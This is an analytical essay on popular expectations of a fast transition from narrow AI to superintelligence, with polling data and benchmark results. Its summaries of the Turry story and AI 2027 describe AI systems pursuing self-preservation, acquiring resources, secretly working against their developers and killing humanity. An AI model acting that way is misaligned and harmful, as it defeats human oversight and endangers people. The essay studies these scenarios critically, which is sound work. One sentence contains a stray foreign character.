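# From Narrow AI to Superintelligence: Popular Expectations of a Fast Transition and the Evidence for Them

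## How popular accounts tell the story from narrow AI to superintelligence

Popular writing on artificial intelligence (AI) often divides its development into three stages. Narrow AI performs one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best people in nearly all of them. These accounts usually present the stages as a single path along which progress accelerates until human life changes beyond recognition. The wording has spread far outside technical circles. UBS's *The evolution of artificial intelligence*, a page for the Swiss bank's clients, lists the stages as the "three phases of AI", and a history in Smithsonian Magazine describes AI matching human intelligence and then surpassing it within days or hours.

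The best-known version is *The AI Revolution*, two long posts that the American writer Tim Urban published on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. The first had 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second appeared, according to a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, recommended both to lay readers in Guan's *Wait But Why* (2015). Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought they were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in years. Because he agreed with most of what Urban wrote, his list of corrections, *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), is a useful check on the details.

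### Urban's version, step by step

Urban begins the first post, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted in full, by imagining someone brought from 1750 to 2015, who might die of shock at cars, phones and live sport. For 1750 to be as shocking, the visitor would have to come from about 12,000 BC, and for 12,000 BC to be as shocking, from more than 100,000 years earlier still. By this reckoning, the time needed for that much change has shrunk from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred. Urban concludes that the world of 2050 may be barely recognisable, and that people fail to expect this because they assume change will continue at its recent pace. Muehlhauser replied that it is disputed whether progress is accelerating. Progress in information technology may well have sped up, but progress in energy and transport may not have, and writers such as Cowen and Gordon argue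 that innovation as a whole has slowed.

Urban then describes three kinds of AI. His examples of narrow AI, from 2015, are map apps, spam filters, Google Translate and the programs that beat chess champions. He defines AGI as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human being can. That is a high bar, and other writers use different ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, counts a system as AGI if it does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, so a machine could meet this definition without meeting Urban's. For superintelligence, Urban borrows the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Urban treats each advance in narrow AI as a step toward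 the later stages, whereas Muehlhauser thought that most such advances would be dead ends, as most had been before.

Urban's account of the move from narrow to general AI has a hardware part and a software part. For the hardware, he uses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, could already perform 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup>, but it cost $390 million and drew 24 megawatts. Urban cared more about how much computing power $1,000 would buy. In 2015 it bought about 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second, a thousandth of the brain's estimated rate, up from a millionth in 2005 and a billionth in 1995. He therefore expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2025.

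That extrapolation requires a faster trend than the one Urban cites. A thousandfold gain in ten years means a doubling every year, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. He states Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, as a doubling about every two years. That rate gives only a 32-fold gain per decade and puts the $1,000 brain near 2035. The yearly doubling comes from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which measured computing speed per dollar.

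Urban admits that nobody knew how to write software that would make the hardware intelligent, and he describes three strategies. Engineers might copy the brain, either loosely with artificial neural networks or exactly by scanning a real brain in thin slices and simulating it. They might imitate evolution by letting programs compete and recombining the winners. Or they might build a computer whose main skills are doing AI research and rewriting its own code, which he suspects is the most promising route. Muehlhauser corrected him on two points. Nobody had yet emulated even the 302-neuron worm brain that Urban offered as an encouraging first step. More importantly, Muehlhauser expected the path to AGI to consist mostly of human engineering, with self-improvement taking over only at or shortly before the end.

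Urban gives two reasons why AI would not pause at the human level. First, a computer with only human intelligence would still have advantages over people. Processors at 2 GHz run ten million times faster than neurons, which peak at about 200 Hz, and computers can also grow to any size, work without rest and share what they learn with one another. The second reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. A system at the level of a dull human would make itself more intelligent, which would make the next improvement easier and larger, and so on until it was far beyond any person. Because the human range, from what Bostrom calls the village idiot to Einstein, is narrow on the scale of intelligence, observers would have little warning.

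In the passage that readers tend to remember, Urban describes a computer that, after decades of work, reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes after that it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban presents this as something that *could* happen, and he does not derive that number or the IQ of 12,952 that he mentions next. It is hard to say what either would mean, because IQ ranks people against one another and can't be multiplied. Muehlhauser objected to the speed, arguing that much knowledge comes from dealing with the world, where even a one-second test is slow by computer standards and some experiments have to wait on slow natural processes.

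The second post, Wait But Why (2015), is more restrained on this point than its reputation suggests. Urban cites a survey in which the median expert gave only a 10% chance of a jump from AGI to superintelligence within two years, and he guesses from this that the typical expert would expect the step to take about twenty years. The two posts therefore include both a transition of two and a half hours and a central estimate of two decades, but magazines repeated the shorter figure.

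Following Bostrom, Urban describes two permanent states a species can reach: extinction and lasting safety from extinction. He thinks superintelligence would probably lead humanity to one or the other. In the good outcome, which he takes largely from Kurzweil, microscopic robots repair the body's cells, ageing reverses, and people gradually merge with machines. Kurzweil has not retreated from this view. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which discusses his predictions critically, reports that he told a festival audience in 2024 that by 2029 a diligent person would gain back a year of life expectancy for each year lived.

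Urban illustrates the other branch with a story about a fifteen-person start-up that builds Turry, a machine that practises writing a thank-you note by hand and improves its own code as it does so. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour so that it can study casual English. A month later every human being is dead, and Turry begins to turn the planet into paper, pens and copies of itself. The story rests on Bostrom's argument that intelligence and final goals can vary separately, so a superintelligent system might still pursue a trivial goal. Such a system needs no malice to harm people, because almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and people are both a threat to it and a源 of atoms it could use. Urban adds that the first superintelligence, even with a lead of days, could suppress all later ones.

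### Where the ideas came from

Very little of this was new in 2015. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good reasoned that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all problems of science and technology, and the result would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, the same two endings that Urban presented more than half a century later.

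The version that everyone quotes is from 1965. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* has an argument of a few lines, which comes apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
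4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn.
5. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves step 4 unstated. The first three steps are hard to fault. If people built the first machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself. But step 5 does not follow from step 4. A chain of improvements need not be an explosion, because the premises don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If every machine added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first machine's gain, however many generations followed. And if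 each generation took ten years to build, even large gains would not look like an explosion to people living through them.

The starting point also matters. Good begins with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, which later writers would call superintelligence, and he does not explain how AI gets there from the human level. Urban starts the explosion at the level of the village idiot, where step 3 no longer holds because a machine of below-average human ability is not a better designer than the specialists who built it. An argument for an explosion that starts this low needs another basis, such as the machine's speed or the number of copies a company can run.

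Retellings have also softened the paper. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and the condition in step 6 is easy to leave out. Gizmodo, for example, ends its quotation just before that condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave popular accounts a rough date for superintelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a "singularity", a word John von Neumann had used about ever-accelerating technology, but Vinge applied it specifically to superhuman intelligence. He argued that once such intelligence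 drives progress, it will create still greater intelligence in even less time, and people will no longer be able to predict what follows. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster.

Vinge's paper, however, does not describe three stages. It describes four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge thinks enhancing people is very likely an easier route than AI alone. He also says the transition might never happen, because if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, hardware might level off before anything wakes up. Like Urban, he distinguishes a mind that is merely fast from one that is better in kind. He asks whether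 a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight, and Urban asks the same about a chimpanzee.

The exponential curve in the story comes from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. The law starts from evolution, in which the best methods of one stage help to create the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes cheaper and more effective, it attracts more money and effort, and the growth rate itself rises. Any single method eventually runs out, but another replaces it; integrated circuits were the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting ten years at twice that rate, ten at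 four times, and so on up to 1,024 times gives 20,460. Urban's statement that this century will achieve a thousand times the progress of the last rests on the same assumption, since ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024, so it adds no evidence for that assumption.

Kurzweil and Good make different arguments. Kurzweil extrapolates from the history of technology in general, while Good reasons from what one kind of machine could do. Urban combines the two when he describes the intelligence explosion as the ultimate example of Kurzweil's law. But Kurzweil insists that growth rates stay finite and that the curve has no actual break. He puts AGI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045, sixteen years later, so the idea of a jump within hours cannot have come from him.

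The popular account of the last step draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence the "takeoff". In Tim Urban's summary on Wait But Why, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to Urban, Bostrom thought a fast takeoff the most likely but admitted that he did not know when it would begin, and that it might be ten years away or at the end of the century.

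### What later accounts changed

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, tells the story month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. Its first agents are unreliable, but by early 2026 they help it improve its algorithms about one and a half times as fast. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2. In March its successor, Agent-3, surpasses the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September Agent-4 surpasses the best human AI researchers, and its copies think about fifty times as fast as people do. Then a memo leaks with evidence that Agent-4 has been working against the company's intentions, and a small committee must decide whether to continue. In one ending it continues, superintelligence arrives within months,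 and AI systems later kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which leaves enormous power with very few people.

This account keeps the old outline, including the forked ending, but a human decision now determines which branch the world takes. It mostly replaces the middle stage with abilities that bear on AI research, first superhuman programming and then superhuman research. This makes Good's mechanism easier to examine, because the account specifies how the AI's abilities at each stage help it reach the next. The takeoff also lasts most of a year instead of hours. The authors have since revised their dates.

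Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, usually avoid the middle term, "AGI", as well as "human-level". In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they explain that "general intelligence" might mean the set of abilities that let humans build a civilisation, the point at which people start arguing over whether humans or machines are smarter, or the point at which they stop. ChatGPT was far more general than any chess program, yet in the summer of 2025 they still guessed that it reasoned less generally than a child. They also note that no one can name the day computers began to play chess at a human level, although that day had passed by the time a machine could crush the world champion. They therefore define only the upper end of the scale. They call an AI superhuman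 if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, and a superintelligence if it is so far ahead that whole groups of people cannot compete with it in any domain that matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares's story ends in human extinction, the worse of Urban's two outcomes, but it depends less on a sudden jump in intelligence. In their book's scenario, the AI starts only slightly smarter than people, and they write that it need not become superintelligent to cause extinction. If they are right, a slow takeoff is less reassuring than Urban's readers might think.

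The heads of AI companies have mostly described a less abrupt transition. In October 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay also titled *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoids the term "AGI", which he considers imprecise and laden with science fiction, and writes instead of "powerful AI". This would be smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields and run in millions of copies, and he thought it could come as early as 2026. He expects it to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. But he rejects the idea that the world would change within seconds or days of its arrival, making at greater length the same objection that Muehlhauser made to the ninety minutes: experiments take time, data are scarce, and laws and habits slow change.

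Sam Altman of OpenAI kept more of the old vocabulary. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he declared that the takeoff had started and called the help researchers were getting from AI a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. In his account, the singularity happens gradually, and people get used to each wonder before the next one comes. Both men run companies that sell the technology, so they have an interest in predicting great benefits at a bearable pace. That doesn't show they are wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

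### Five claims in one story

Without the time travellers and the handwriting machine, the three-stage account makes five claims:

1. AI develops through the three stages in order: narrow, general, superhuman.
2. General AI is near.
3. The step from general to superhuman AI is short.
4. It is short because AI improves AI.
5. The result changes everything quickly, for very good or very ill.

The first two claims don't imply any of the others, but popular accounts present them all as a package, so a reader who accepts the first two can easily feel committed to the rest. Sarma and colleagues treat the reach of current methods, the speed of takeoff and the speed at which AI spreads through society as separate disputes, each with its own evidence. The writers in this section also combine the claims in different ways. Kurzweil expects general AI in 2029 but allows sixteen years for what comes after,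 so he accepts claim 2 but only a fairly weak version of claim 3. According to Urban, Bostrom had no firm view on claim 2 but held a strong view on claim 3.

Claim 1 could be false even if other claims are true. An AI might surpass every human programmer and still be worse than a child at loading a dishwasher. If programming is what speeds up AI research, self-improvement could begin without general AI. Vinge's enhanced humans would also reach superhuman intelligence without it.

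Readers most often conflate claims 3 and 4. Claim 4 as worded presupposes claim 3, since it explains why the step is short, but the mechanism it names, recursive self-improvement, can operate without making the step short. Ord defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases in which it only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, and cases in which the gains fizzle out. AI could therefore improve AI for decades without any sudden jump. The step could also be short without recursive self-improvement. A company with a human-level system and many chips might run a million copies at high speed, and so quickly reach something superhuman without the system having redesigned anything.

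On claim 5, Amodei accepts the prospect of very capable AI within a few years but expects hospitals, regulators and laboratories to set much of the pace of change, which makes a short takeoff less likely to lead to a quick transformation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe even from an AI only modestly ahead of people, so in their view disaster doesn't require a short takeoff.

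## What the public expects, according to polls

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about claim 5, that AI will bring something very good or very bad, but far fewer about when general AI will arrive or how soon superintelligence would follow. The answers don't show whether people's beliefs are right, since few respondents have any special knowledge of where AI is heading.

### Survival and the pace of development

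In a September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, a share that press reports rounded up to two-thirds. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought that outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that another 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. The partisan gap was smaller than on most subjects, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

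In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the possible benefits. About half thought that AI executives who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Events just before the poll may have raised these numbers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and a researcher had left Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives. The question also set no date, so someone who expects disaster in 2300 could give the same answer as someone who expects it next year.

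A CBS News poll published the same week gives a milder picture. In *Will AI harm humans?*, Anthony Salvanto and two colleagues report that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Americans are hopeful about scientific advances but fearful for jobs, and are more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

Blue Rose Research, another polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. The writer Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the results in November:

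- 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.
- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 72% opposed legal rights for AI.
- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.
- 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

These figures measure what people want, and a respondent can dislike a world without work while thinking it will never come. The figures still complicate claim 5, because most respondents would consider much of the "very good" ending bad. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right", but that may go too far for the question about work. The idea of a world without work leaves open how people would live, so some respondents may have been rejecting poverty rather than leisure.

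In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A YouGov poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June had found almost the same share, 65%, saying AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

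Three years earlier the figure was 49%, according to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* by the Sentience Institute, a research group concerned with digital minds. Part of the rise since then may come from people making up their minds. In 2023, 19% were uncertain, and about 60% of those who gave an opinion already thought development was too fast. Among people with an opinion, the share was about 65% in the Associated Press poll and 74% in YouGov's.

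### Jobs and science

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. When CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May 2026, 65% said AI would lower the number of jobs in the country, 18% said it would raise it and 17% expected no effect. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 70% said AI was likely to reduce job opportunities and 7% expected more. The 70% figure was up 14 points from the previous year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports the largest majority, from a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly eight in ten expected fewer American jobs over the next decade and 6% expected more. The share who believed that AI does more harm than good had also risen in a year, from 31% to nearly 40%, after two years in which attitudes had improved, according to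 Gallup (2026).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the fullest set of answers. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked about 1,300 adults what kind of impact AI would have in thirteen areas over the next ten years. It asked about seven of the areas in February and March and the other six in June and July. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. For employment and jobs, 58% expected a negative impact and 12% a positive one. Expectations were worst for privacy, where 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one.

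Frequent users of AI were more optimistic than non-users about its effects on medical research, but not about its effects on jobs. Among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 72% expected good effects on medical research, compared with 31% of those who hadn't used it at all. Nearly equal shares of the two groups, 57% and 58%, expected a negative impact on jobs. People also worried less about their own work than about work in general. In the spring, 29% feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Since 30% of respondents were not working, that is about 41% of those who were.

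Many people are both hopeful and fearful about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both. Almost two-thirds agreed that AI would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries that people should not cross.

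All of these polls surveyed Americans, and their pessimism about work may not extend to other countries. In its review of earlier research, the Sentience Institute notes that workers, especially in emerging markets, feel more positive than negative about automation.

### When people expect general and superhuman AI

Few pollsters ask when people expect advanced AI to arrive, but the Sentience Institute did in a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median respondent expected AGI in two years and both "human-level AI" and superintelligence in five. Taken at face value, this is a more extreme version of the three-stage account than Urban's, with no interval between human-level AI and superintelligence.

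Respondents probably did not mean that. The institute deliberately left the terms undefined to record how people understood them unaided. Most definitions of AGI require human-level ability, so a three-year gap between AGI and human-level AI makes little sense. A simpler reading is that many people gave a small round number for anything that sounded advanced. According to BroBible, which relays a New Scientist article about the AIMS surveys, 30% believed that AGI already existed. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) still summarizes the series as showing that the public expects general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. It is safer to conclude that people use these terms for something they consider near than to rely on any particular date.

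Respondents who were given definitions distinguished between expert-level and superhuman AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. The survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish. It defined "superhuman AI" as systems that would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the respondents, 75% thought that someone would develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought that someone would develop superhuman AI. But they expected superhuman AI to take much longer, and few thought that expert-level AI would lead to it quickly.

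That result bears directly on claim 3, and the survey's wording makes it stronger evidence. When describing superhuman AI, the firm told respondents that many researchers think the transition could take months or even weeks, because AI systems could speed up their own improvement. This should have pushed people toward expecting a fast transition, yet most did not expect one. This one survey suggests that Americans believe superhuman AI is coming but don't expect a sudden jump to it.

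The firm also tested respondents' knowledge of current AI by asking which of sixteen things it could already do. Of the high scorers, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of the low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79% against 48%). These results count against the idea that people fear AI only because they know little about it.

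People are even more cautious about the pace when the questions are concrete. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated forecasting survey, includes members of the public alongside specialists. In spring 2026, participants forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts', according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AIMS respondents who expected AGI in two years when surveyed in 2023 probably weren't thinking of a machine that could reliably do a day's programming.

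The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, labelled "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, and the rise of humans is at level 10. The public's average was 7.25, little changed from nine months earlier and below the experts' 8.06. The public's rating is hard to reconcile with widespread fear of extinction, unless people place the danger after 2040 or give it a small probability. It suggests that the public typically expects a large but familiar kind of change, while seeing a terrible outcome as possible.

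Even so, a slight majority of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said in March that AI had developed faster than they expected.

### How much the answers depend on the question

Wording matters most in questions about extinction. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which only 27% thought AI *likely* to cause human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could honestly answer "moderate risk" to the first question and "not likely" to the second. In the AIMS supplement of 2023, 52% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were very or somewhat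 concerned that "a technology" would do so, but the question didn't name a specific one. Because wording alone can change the result this much, comparing two differently worded polls can't show whether fear of extinction is growing.

Support for slowing AI is firmer, but its size also depends on the alternatives offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters chose careful development when Fox News asked them to choose between that and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people would say they oppose care, so the AIMS supplement provides a better test by asking about both support and opposition. When asked whether they supported regulation that slows AI development, 71% said yes, but when asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. These figures add up to 108%, so some of the agreement must come from a habit of saying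 yes. Even counting all 37% as opponents leaves a majority of 63%.

Poll results also depend on who is asked. In late 2024 Pauketat and her colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample and 1,510 from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the first group and 57% in the second, and the groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Adjusting for age, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap. Individuals' answers also change over time. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed people again after about four months, the correlation between their two answers on AI's overall impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers.

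Poll questions use the term "AI" for things as different as a household thermostat and a technology that might end humanity. Interviewers for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) told thermostat owners that some thermostats use AI to learn a household's heating patterns, then asked whether theirs used AI. Only 13% said yes.

### Whether people act on the fear

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Many more would probably have done both if people believed in the danger the way they believe in rising rent.

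The headline's "don't care" is still too strong. Respondents could name only two concerns, and they may have left out a danger because they think it distant or beyond any politician's control. The Associated Press poll, in which eight in ten said human control of AI is extremely or very important, may overstate concern because respondents could call any number of goals important without choosing among them. Together the two polls suggest a belief that is widespread but seldom decides a vote. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, after which opinion could change quickly. The same poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI already affects most.

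## Whether AI has developed through the three stages

Part of claim 1 is true by definition. Superintelligence can't arrive before general AI, because a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks also at least equals them in those tasks. Evidence is relevant only to whether there is a distinct middle stage, in which AI roughly matches people across most intellectual work without far exceeding them in much of it. Urban's account of AI climbing from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein includes such a stage, however brief.

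The record fits the first half of the claim, from narrow to general, much better than the second. AI did move from programs that did one thing to programs that attempt almost anything, but these broad systems did not then match people at every task. By late 2026 the best of them were improving results mathematicians had been stuck on for decades, yet they still failed at some jobs that experienced people finish in a day or two.

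### From one task to many

A chess engine, the simplest example of narrow AI, does not fit the three-stage account well, because the account combines range and ability in a single scale. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, but it had passed every human level of skill at the game when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The word "narrow" therefore describes its range and not its ability.

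In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google separated performance from generality. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) describes their grid, which has six levels of performance (no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman) and two columns, narrow and general. An emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a competent one is as good as half of skilled adults. In the grid, Deep Blue is a narrow virtuoso system and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow superhuman one. Morris's team put the language models behind ChatGPT in the general column, but only at the emerging level.

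On this grid, AI reached the top of the narrow column before it got past the lowest AI level of the general one. Developers did not reach the general column by joining narrow programs together, and nothing from Deep Blue's chess search went into ChatGPT. Muehlhauser's view that most narrow advances would be dead ends looks right, but machine translation, which Urban listed as narrow AI in 2015, was a major exception. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper on translation.

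The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* placed the world of mid-2025 perhaps halfway between a time when AI was clearly less intelligent than people and a time when which of them is smarter depends on the task. Since then, broad systems have begun to outperform narrow ones at the tasks the narrow ones were built for, as one would expect from the three-stage account. In RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed most of the systems built specifically to control robots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's skill with robots had improved even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

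### Theorems and bugs

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a harder case. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes two results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result on close primes was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped bring it down to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

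Other models have comparable results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it out so fully that a computer can check every step.

OpenAI also gave Astra 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), which corresponds to 32 of the 41. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list its failures on the other nine among the weaknesses that still make human help necessary.

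The nine misses are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI included only bugs that someone there had already fixed, which guarantees a human score of 100%, but any single researcher given all 41 might miss some too. Astra may well be better at this than the typical programmer. Still, if intelligence were a ladder with theorem-proving near the top, there would be no reason to expect any misses of this kind.

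Feedback probably explains much of the pattern. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but a fault in a training experiment may show up only after an expensive run, and finding it can mean searching a large codebase without knowing what to look for. If progress depends on easy checking, AI will improve fastest at tasks with clear right answers, however hard people find them.

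Leading models also have different strengths. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra scored higher than the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath (97.6% to 87.8%) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%). Mowshowitz found that the newer Fable 5.2 made a large gain over Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. Its gains on some other tests were minimal, and he still preferred Opus for editing.

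Some of the remaining weaknesses are hard to score. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The model built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Its confident readings of the poems also did not take into account what Auden had said about them. The model identified none of these problems itself, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out. He concedes that his instructions may have been partly at fault.

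### What the two best-known tests measure

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning with closed questions written by specialists in many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's November announcement. Models have improved, but two things exaggerate the gain. The organisers had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which kept the first scores low, and today's models can use tools that the first ones did not have. The exam also covers only part of what experts do, since their work rarely consists of answering questions with known answers.

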